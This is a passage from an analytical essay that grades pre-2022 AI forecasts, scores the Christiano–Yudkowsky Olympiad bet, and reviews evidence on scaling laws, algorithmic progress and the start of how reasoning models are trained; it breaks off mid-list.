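Kokotajlo meant to continue past 2026. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he said that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI took over the world, with a "singularity" between 2027 and 2029. He found the takeover hard and confusing to write, so he posted the years through 2026 first and never finished the 2027 installment. He thought many readers who expected advanced AI to be twenty years away had accepted the story without noticing where it was heading.

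This ending does not count for or against him here, because he published it after 2021 and its dates were still in the future at the end of 2025. His good record for 2022 to 2024 also provides little evidence about whether the ending is right. The years he originally published mostly describe companies improving and selling a known technology, while the draft for 2027 describes AI speeding up its own development. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, describes that process in detail. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), he and his colleagues found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65 percent of the pace they had predicted.

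## How confidently each camp wrote

Kokotajlo warned readers that his story would soon go wrong, while Marcus gave no such warning about his central claim. But most of these authors were bold about one thing and cautious about another, and the scaling writers were not always the more modest ones. The table gives each author's firmest and most cautious statements from before 2022. The counts in the last column are approximate because one sentence can contain several claims.

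| Author | Stated probability | Strongest assertion | Strongest hedge | Claims with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | at least 10 percent that his analysis would be useful | human-level AI is at least a century away | less than one chance in a thousand of being right in every respect | 2, both about a century out |
| Hawkins | none | deep-learning systems will never be intelligent | the technology to build a thinking machine may not exist yet | none |
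| Marcus | none | AI systems without internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2" | "nobody quite knows" what AI will evolve into | 1, loosely ("within a few years") |
| Lee | over 80 percent for the technologies in his stories | AGI needs "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning" | he may have overestimated or underestimated some technologies | nearly all share one deadline, 2041 |
| Branwen | none for the scaling hypothesis | "If the ingredients are there, it's going to happen" | "I don't know" what a larger model would learn | 2 (2027 and 2038) |
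| Cotra | 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052, almost 80 percent by 2100 | 90 percent of the weight goes to her six anchors | "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" | 3 |
| Kokotajlo | none for the story | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" (in 2026) | "I fully expect the actual world to diverge quickly" | 35 for 2022 to 2024 alone |

### Premise, date and detail

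Branwen was the most confident about the scaling premise. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!" By fanatics he meant the few researchers who had believed in very large networks early on. But he also admitted "I was wrong and they were right" about people he had once dismissed, because GPT-3's success had surprised him.

He also mocked the calm, respectable tone in which experts had dismissed large networks, and compared it to a 1940 Scientific American article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb. He complained that experts who speak this way make no numerical predictions that could turn out false and won't say what fact would change their minds. This is partly fair, because he had changed his own mind, while the critics, he charged, had been wrong and learned nothing from it. But he didn't give a probability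 for the scaling hypothesis either. In December 2020 he noted that almost no researcher would go on record about what a model with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters could do, but he had said little about that himself apart from his estimate for the WinoGrande test.

Kokotajlo was bold about details in *What 2026 looks like*, at least in form. He wrote in the present tense and even had Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election, which Donald Trump won. But he also said in it that writing the story made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future." His corrections suggest he meant it. The day after posting, he added a note that the Chinese chatbot market was already worth $420 million a year. When the researcher Katja Grace told him he had probably exaggerated how many Americans would get their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit, he added a note about that too.

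His warning applied much more to the events than to the method, which is deep learning throughout. A reader who took it seriously would have doubted the Harris victory, but not necessarily that language models could become agents.

Marcus was surer about what would fail than about what would work. He began by conceding that nobody knew what AI would become in the coming decades, and he wrote that "stronger medicine may be needed" than Bengio's proposals for improving deep learning. He was firmer about existing methods. He wrote that applying raw computing power to open-ended problems gave results that were "invariably" too spotty to rely on, and that there was "no hope" of robust AI without deep understanding. He gave few dates, so most of his claims can't be shown wrong by a deadline passing, as a forecast for 2025 can.

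Cotra expressed caution more in her text than in her numbers. Algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least, and in a note that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, she saw "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the published rates. Her graph did not include this uncertainty, so readers of the note had a reason to spread her probabilities more widely but no indication of how widely. Alexander adds that people often treat uncertainty about a forecast as a reason to relax, although AI could just as easily come earlier than forecast as later.

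Hanson gave low odds to the world he described in detail. He was far more confident that ordinary AI would progress slowly, and that forecast has held up poorly. Lee gave a probability for the technologies he included but none for his claim that AGI needed a dozen breakthroughs, although his whole case against AGI by 2041 depended on it.

### What experts thought in 2012 and 2013

Branwen's complaint about experts can be checked against what AI researchers said. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of the 549 people contacted (31 percent) replied. Respondents could choose any number of approaches from a list of seventeen.

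| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| The scientific study of the mind (cognitive science) | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods taken from research on how the brain computes | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large data sets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
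| Systems built on logic | 21.3% |

Respondents chose nearly five approaches each on average, but no approach had a majority. More than a third chose each of the three ingredients of the scaling premise (neural networks, hardware and data), though the published shares don't show how many people chose all three. Slightly more chose the study of the mind. A writer in either camp who claimed to know the method was therefore much more certain than this group, though respondents had little time to absorb AlexNet's success in 2012. By 2020, when Branwen and Marcus wrote, there was far more evidence about neural networks.

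The sample makes the exact order unreliable. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their response rate was 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for the hundred most-cited AI authors and 10 percent for a Greek professional association. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences from which the two most responsive groups came. They also describe the list as an eclectic mix whose particular options were "not of much significance", because the question was mainly meant to make people think about methods before they gave dates.

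Support for whole brain emulation differed sharply between the groups surveyed. In the conference group on general intelligence, 46 percent chose it, but none of the 29 leading authors did. Hanson, who thought emulation would come first, held a view that had a following among people whose goal was general intelligence but apparently none among the most-cited researchers.

The typical respondent gave such a machine a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. These respondents made numerical predictions, and quite uncertain ones, so Branwen's description of experts as people who never make any doesn't fit them. The approaches they chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave, which supports treating a forecast's method and its date separately.

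### The Olympiad bet

None of the main texts gives a clear probability for a question that has since been settled, so the best example comes from outside the six cases. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

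In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano described a bet with Yudkowsky, staked on credibility, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after emailing him Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16 percent.

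OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* includes a statement describing two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, as the terms required. Another statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, said that the model was experimental and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. An unreleased model would have broken the original Olympiad challenge's rule that the AI be open source, but Yudkowsky had already said that his probability was only for the technical ability.

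The forecasting site Manifold also hosted a market on the outcome, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. On its page, Christiano confirmed before the contest that he would count only a 2025 Olympiad result from a system built before the contest. The market closed on 9 December. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post, it resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

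There are two common ways to score a probability. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score depends on the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −log₂ *p*

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0 on both. The worst Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score, measured in bits, has no upper limit. One of Christiano's readers had also posted an estimate of 30 percent.

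| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
| The reader | 30% | 0.490 | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Someone tossing a coin | 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

Yudkowsky scored exactly one bit better than Christiano because he had given the result twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have been ahead by about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had published both margins in advance. Neither man scored well, since both had thought gold unlikely. The reader, who called the 30 percent forecast "just an intuition" when asked for the reasoning, scored better than both.

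### Why the believer in sudden change won

People who expect smooth progress usually forecast by extending a trend, but Christiano wrote that theorem proving had almost no trend to extend because few people had invested in it. He relied instead on his sense of how hard Olympiad problems would be for a machine, though he had never worked in the field. Looking through past contests had already made him less confident, because in some years a competitor could win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and an easy set might come up in any of the four years a machine had to succeed.

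Yudkowsky trusted such judgments less, so he left more probability for a surprise. Christiano had said beforehand that losing would suggest he was too sure of his own picture of the future. He separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, which he considered a better test of what was difficult for machines. A gold medal didn't require solving the hardest problem, and the 2025 systems won theirs by solving five problems out of six.

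The result doesn't show that progress was sudden. The question was whether an AI would win gold by a certain date, which could happen through one jump or many small improvements. Google DeepMind had reached silver a year earlier. Christiano had put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20 percent and said he would draw no conclusions from either medal.

It also doesn't show much about the two forecasters. If Yudkowsky's estimate of 16 percent was correct, he would gain one bit 16 percent of the time and lose 0.13 bits the rest of the time, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits. He would need around twenty independent bets of this kind to expect to be one bit ahead. He gained a whole bit from this one because an event happened that he had considered unlikely.

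Taken literally, one bit means a person who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano originally wrote this in his post. A reader objected that it was far too strong when neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a change of about 5 percent. Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as advice and moved the sentence to a footnote. The two had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a comparable risk, but found none that would be settled in time. The bet therefore tested Christiano's confidence much more severely than Yudkowsky's.

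The result can still be important evidence about AI. Beforehand, Christiano expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30 to 50 percent. But it is weak evidence about whether AI needs a new paradigm, since he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. People on both sides of the dispute over a new paradigm have also expected gradual change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Hanson, who expected emulations rather than larger networks, argued against Yudkowsky that the AI revolution would be gradual.

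### Which camp can be scored

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the things they call 80 percent likely come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many forecasts with stated probabilities and known outcomes. None of the six cases has such a record yet, but the scaling writers come closer.

Cotra gave explicit probabilities, starting with a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031. Her log-score penalty will be 3.32 bits if it has arrived by then and 0.15 bits if it hasn't. The typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey also incurred a 0.15-bit penalty when 2022 passed without a machine that could do most jobs. Kokotajlo made many dated claims but gave no probabilities for them, so Spicer's grades measure his accuracy but not his calibration. Spicer graded 19 claims clearly right and 7 clearly wrong, a better record than a reader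 would have guessed from Kokotajlo's warning that the world would quickly diverge from his scenario. Branwen wrote scornfully but made few claims that can be scored.

Most of the new-paradigm camp's claims can't be scored. If Marcus's "no hope" and Hawkins's "never" mean a probability of zero, the logarithmic penalty for being wrong would be infinite, and even if they mean 1 percent, it would be 6.64 bits. But neither man named an event and a date that would trigger the penalty. Until critics and defenders agree on what counts as robust or intelligent, such claims can look right every year with no risk to the people who made them. The scaling writers gave dates, which made their errors easier to identify. That is a virtue in a forecaster, but it doesn't show that their judgment was better.

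Hanson and Lee are the exceptions. Hanson bet Fox at even odds that emulations would come first, so his forecast will eventually be scored, though perhaps not for a very long time. Lee's forecasts can be checked in 2041. If each technology in his book has an 80 percent chance of existing by then, about sixteen out of any twenty should exist. Fewer than twelve would be hard to attribute to bad luck, provided the technologies succeeded or failed independently of one another.

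## How much of the progress of 2020 to 2025 came from more computing power

The scaling writers expected progress chiefly because they thought more computing power, spent mainly on larger networks, would keep lowering a model's prediction error, and that lower error would bring new abilities. Researchers have since tested each part of that reasoning, and the part about larger networks has held up least well.

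### The 2020 law and its advice

Kaplan and colleagues found that, if nothing else holds a model back, its error falls as a fixed power of the compute used to train it:

error = constant × C⁻⁰·⁰⁵

C is training compute. The small exponent means that each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 percent of the remaining error. Each further 11 percent reduction therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

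A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

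Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised spending most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five times bigger and using only about twice as much text.

OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-3, training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Other developers did the same. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

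Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a contradiction in their results. Their recipe added training text so slowly that, beyond a certain scale, the performance it predicted would be better than that amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-3, announced the same year, used more than a third of that amount. The largest training runs of 2024 used dozens of times more than 10,000 petaflop-days, and models were still improving. In hindsight, the contradiction looks like a sign that the recipe used too little text.

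### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind measured the trade-off again with larger models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their methods, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. The smallest models at each budget had too few parameters to make full use of their training text, and the largest were trained on too little text. The error was lowest in between, and as the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. Developers usually remember this as 20 tokens per parameter.

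The rule sets D equal to 20N, so the formula for compute becomes C = 120N². Under this rule, GPT-3's computing budget would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on about one trillion tokens. That is less than a third of GPT-3's size and more than three times as much text as it was trained on.

The two rules diverge further as budgets grow:

| Budget and rule | Parameters | Tokens |
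|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI built it | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| GPT-3's budget, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion |
| 100 times GPT-3's budget, by the 2020 advice | 5 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 100 times GPT-3's budget, 20 tokens per parameter | 510 billion | 10 trillion |

xAI trained Grok-2 in 2024 with about a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-3. Anyone who took the 2020 advice literally would therefore have expected models with trillions of parameters by then, as Branwen did.

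Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much training text. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and WinoGrande is the common-sense test for which Branwen had made his only numerical estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | WinoGrande, without examples |
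|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 43.9% | 70.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 67.6% | 74.9% |

Gopher has 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3 but scored no higher on WinoGrande, while the much smaller Chinchilla scored almost five points higher. Chinchilla also beat the 63.4 percent on MMLU that 73 competitive forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023.

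This is a single comparison between two large training runs, which differed in more than size and amount of text. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Its training text was more than four times as long, and therefore more likely to include some of the test questions, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged. But Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, so the result is hard to attribute to a few leaked answers.

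### How much GPT-3 lost by being too big

The difference between 175 billion and 51 billion parameters makes GPT-3 look like an enormous waste. A formula from the same study gives a milder answer:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

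The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data for 240 training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods in Hoffmann's study and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded some of the numbers too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, so the replication strengthened the rule.

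With those constants, GPT-3's shortage of text costs it about 0.13 nats of error and its limited size about 0.06. A balanced model with the same budget would have about 0.09 from each cause. The total falls by less than 0.02 nats, an improvement that OpenAI could also have bought with about 1.6 times as much compute. For Gopher, the same calculation gives about 2.3 times. So the bad advice was fairly cheap at GPT-3's scale and would have become much more expensive as budgets grew. (The constants describe DeepMind's text and models, so they are only a rough guide to OpenAI's.)

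The ratio of 20 gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterward, so it doesn't suit every product. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. This moved the industry even further from the idea that a better model is mainly a bigger one.

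### Why the first law was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes by repeating the 2020 experiment and correcting one thing at a time. They tracked an exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and a higher one means that model size should grow faster.

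| Set-up, on one of their two collections of text | Exponent |
|---|---|
| The 2020 experiment, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the operations in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, without that schedule | 0.50 |

The exponent published in 2020 was 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had partly corrected for poorly tuned settings. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the discrepancy, turned out to matter little.

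The other mistakes mostly affected small models. Leaving out the last layer understates the computation by roughly 10 percent in the larger models and roughly 90 percent in the smallest. The warm-up, a period in which the parameters are changed only in small steps, was so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended, and they needed extra text to get through it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text and larger ones relatively little, which made enlarging the model look like a better use of computing power than adding text.

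*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, reached a similar conclusion through a different analysis. It attributes the difference between the two laws to the 2020 study leaving out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, combined with the small size of its models. Most of that study's training runs used fewer than 100 million parameters. OpenAI then applied the results to a model more than a thousand times larger. Branwen followed the best evidence available in 2020, but that evidence favored larger models largely because of how the experiment had been run.

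### A good conclusion from a wrong trend

Branwen's extrapolation to human-level prediction used another number from OpenAI. In 2018 the company reported that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. Later measurements of growth are much lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1-fold a year for notable models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5-fold a year for the models that use the most compute.

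| What grew | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, by OpenAI's 2018 trend | 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 200,000× |
| Compute of notable models | 5.9 months | 4.1× | about 1,200× |
| Compute of the largest models | 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,100× |
| Effective compute, by Epoch AI's figures | 3.5 months | 10.7× | about 140,000× |

The last row, which comes from the comparison that exposed Cotra's error, includes gains from better algorithms. It is very close to the first row, which leaves them out. Someone in 2020 who extended OpenAI's trend for five years and assumed that algorithms would not improve would have arrived at almost the right total. They would have overestimated the growth in hardware at least 60-fold, but ignoring algorithms would have nearly canceled that mistake.

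Such a forecaster would have been right about how fast AI would advance but would still fail the mechanism check. The check matters because people also drew false conclusions from the same trend. Between about 2018 and 2021, some calculated that a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. They argued that nobody would pay that, so the growth had to stop, and an "AI winter" of lost interest and funding would follow unless AGI arrived first.

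They were right that nobody would spend $1 trillion on a training run. But budgets grew slowly enough for companies to keep paying, Chinchilla showed that developers could get more from each unit of compute than the 2020 scaling law suggested, and no AI winter came. Their argument was reasonable given the public figures, but it led to a worse forecast than assuming that AI would keep improving.

### How fast algorithms improved

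Researchers have estimated in several ways how much compute better algorithms save each year, and their answers are far apart.

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues used results from hundreds of language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the study found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with a rate of about 2.8-fold a year. Whitfill later argued that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high. Larger models also tended to use newer methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size from those of the methods.

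Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores to place models on a common scale of ability. One of its methods compares models that reached the same level at different dates and estimates how much less training compute the later one used. The estimated reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". There are few pairs of models to compare, and short intervals between them can produce absurd rates. For instance, a fivefold saving in one month converts to a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

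MIRI's much higher estimate is for "catch-up" progress, the decline in the computing power needed to reproduce an ability that an earlier model already had. Reproducing an ability can take much less computing power than achieving it first, partly because a small model can be trained on a larger one's answers. Catch-up progress is therefore a poor measure of what improved the best models.

Each estimate implies a different answer about how much of the progress came from compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it doubles about 2.3 times. If algorithms improve 3-fold, that adds about 1.6 doublings, so compute supplies 59 percent of the total. The last column does the same for each estimate, always with 5-fold growth in compute:

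| Estimate | Method | Gain from algorithms per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments on small models, extended to larger ones | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | statistics on published language models | 2.8× | 61% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | range from a 2024 study | 2× to 6× | 47–70% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | pairs of models at the same level of ability | about 10× (2× to 400×) | 41% (21–70%) |
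| MIRI | cost of catching up with earlier models | 16× to 60× | 28–37% |

The top two rows cover 2012 to 2023 and measure how well a model predicts text. The Rosetta Stone estimate depends on test scores, so it can also include improvements from later training stages, which may explain part of the difference. In every estimate, compute was a major cause of progress but not close to the only one. For the best models of 2020 to 2025, the most reasonable figure for compute's share seems to be between half and two-thirds, but the evidence doesn't rule out a much smaller share.

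### Why nobody can state the split exactly

Even perfect measurements might not settle what percentage of the progress came from more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small modern transformer to see how much each had helped. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplied together, the individual gains, including the switch from an older kind of network, would give a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements overlapped and the measured total was only 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes the team had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000.

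They found most of the missing efficiency gain when they varied the size of the models. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were the main type of language model before 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both trends to the compute budgets of 2023 has the transformer needing about 350 times less. Together, the transformer, the switch to Chinchilla's rule and the smaller improvements account for a 3,360-fold gain, or almost twelve doublings. More than ten of those doublings come from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, both of which help more at larger scale.

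When the gain from a new design depends on scale, its apparent size depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose a laboratory starts with a small LSTM and ends with a large transformer. Counting the change of design first makes it seem to account for a factor of 8, with the rest of the progress coming from compute. Counting the increase in scale first makes the same change of design seem to account for a factor of 29.

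The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Algorithms appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but not at all when they are compared with ordinary transformers, because the mixture of experts saves a constant factor of two. No new algorithm is introduced during the series, so the apparent progress comes entirely from using more compute on a design that makes better use of it than LSTMs do.

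Discovering better algorithms also takes computing power. A method that helps only large models can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues needed more than 400 training runs to find their rule, including runs of models much larger than those in the 2020 study. If companies had been unable to afford bigger experiments, developers might have kept following the old advice for years. Some of the progress credited to algorithms in the estimates therefore came indirectly from more computing power.

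These findings support the writers who expected progress to come from scaling, but they rest on experiments with small models. The models had at most 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the 350-fold figure comes from extending their curves to much larger computing budgets. The 2020 scaling law went wrong through the same kind of extrapolation. Better settings for LSTMs could also shrink the difference, because researchers have spent far less effort on learning how to scale them.

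The experiments also left out changes in training data. One data set released in 2024 was claimed to give a tenfold efficiency gain, and in September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published the essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If they are right, much of the recent improvement came from choosing better text, which would not show up in a count of operations or in the design of the network.

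If two changes did produce most of the gain, progress in algorithms has been less steady than Cotra's model assumed and closer to Yudkowsky's picture of occasional, very important ideas. But the transformer was already three years old when Cotra published her forecast, and the change after 2020 was in how much compute developers could put through it. It was therefore not the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had warned her about.

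### From lower error to new abilities

Lower prediction error is useful only if it makes a model better at other tasks. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it does, and suggested that smooth improvement in error might hide apparently sudden changes in ability.

On a multiple-choice test, a model can get better at predicting the right answer and still score worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 4 percent and the most likely wrong answer 3 percent, while a larger model gives them 8 and 10 percent. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found this problem across five families of models. On a test of science questions, the probability of the right answer rose closely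 in step with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When the paper compared that probability with those of the other options, only about 40 percent of the questions still showed so close a relationship, and the link between compute and plain right-or-wrong scores was weaker again.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as error fell in only 18 (39 percent). In the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On the same set of common-sense questions, models in one study improved smoothly while those in another got better and then worse, partly because the number of answer choices differed.

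Some of this disorder may come from studying weak models over a narrow range. On one test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, but another found a trend across models with a wider range of error. Still, someone who knew only how much error would fall could not have confidently predicted which tasks would improve.

At the end of 2025, a team at Apple reported much better results by leaving prediction error out of the calculation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test accuracy directly from training compute:

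−log(accuracy) = A/Cᵅ

A and α are constants for each test. If ten times the compute halves the left side, a model that answers 25 percent of the questions correctly would reach 50 percent with ten times the compute, 71 percent with a hundred times and 84 percent with a thousand times. Accuracy rises quickly in the middle of the range and levels off near the top, as it does on many real tests.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the training runs that used less compute, and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over twelve tests was about 2 percentage points. It was 1.2 points for WinoGrande and 5.6 for a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that earlier methods did worse because they first predicted the error and then used that to predict the score, so mistakes in the two steps added up.

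These results are compatible with the pessimistic ones. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models the same way and kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed for their main test, while Lourie and colleagues compared models across different data and experimental set-ups. A company that controls its own training can apparently make useful predictions about its next model. OpenAI used models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems.

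But predicting the next model is much easier than forecasting five years of AI. A factor of 6.7 is little more than one year's growth in compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no agreement on how far researchers can safely extend such a curve. Only 13 of the papers trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and many left out details that can change the result, such as how they counted parameters.

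The Apple formula has two limits that matter more for the dispute over scaling. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to scores at least 5 points better than guessing, because lower ones were too erratic, so it can't be used to predict an ability that smaller models completely lack. The main version of the formula also assumes that accuracy would reach 100 percent with unlimited compute. That is convenient for fitting a curve, but it means the formula can't provide evidence on whether scaling removes the last failures, which is what Marcus and the scaling writers disagree about.

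### Which parts of the mechanism held

In published results, error kept falling smoothly, as the scaling writers had predicted. Researchers had to correct their estimates of how fast it would fall and how best to use more computing power, but they found no point at which larger training runs stopped reducing error. A forecaster who expected deep learning to stall soon after GPT-3 would have been wrong.

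Model size was the wrong thing to emphasize, because it was only one way to use compute and developers increasingly found better ones after 2022. This counts against Branwen, who told readers in a 2020 essay to expect trillions of parameters, although his argument also included more training on more varied data. It counts less against Kokotajlo, who expected growth in size to stall, though he didn't foresee the switch to smaller models trained on more text.

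The rule of 20 tokens per parameter barely changes Cotra's estimate. For a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, her figure for a brain-sized machine, it gives about 10³¹ operations, almost exactly her median for the shortest training horizon. She misjudged how quickly algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and no scaling law could have corrected that.

Models with lower error did become more capable overall, but the link between error and abilities was weaker than the forecasts required. Five years of research have mostly explained why Branwen could not say which abilities would appear.

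Whether the scaling writers were right that AI needed no new ideas depends on how big a change must be to count as a new idea. Algorithms improved enormously, so progress took more than running the methods of 2020 on more chips. But the largest identified gains in pretraining came from the transformer, a 2017 design, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This is what broad scaling predicts, because neither changed the principle by which models learn. The claim that no new ideas were needed is most open to challenge in reinforcement learning and the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering, both of which Gundlach and colleagues leave out.

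## Whether reasoning models were scaling or a new paradigm

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both companies credit large-scale reinforcement learning for the long reasoning these models write out before answering. Of the changes since GPT-3, this is the strongest candidate for a new idea. If it is one, the scaling premise explains only part of AI's improvement after 2020.

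### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe DeepSeek's method in detail. They started with a transformer that had been through pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer can mark. Each question went through four steps:

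1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
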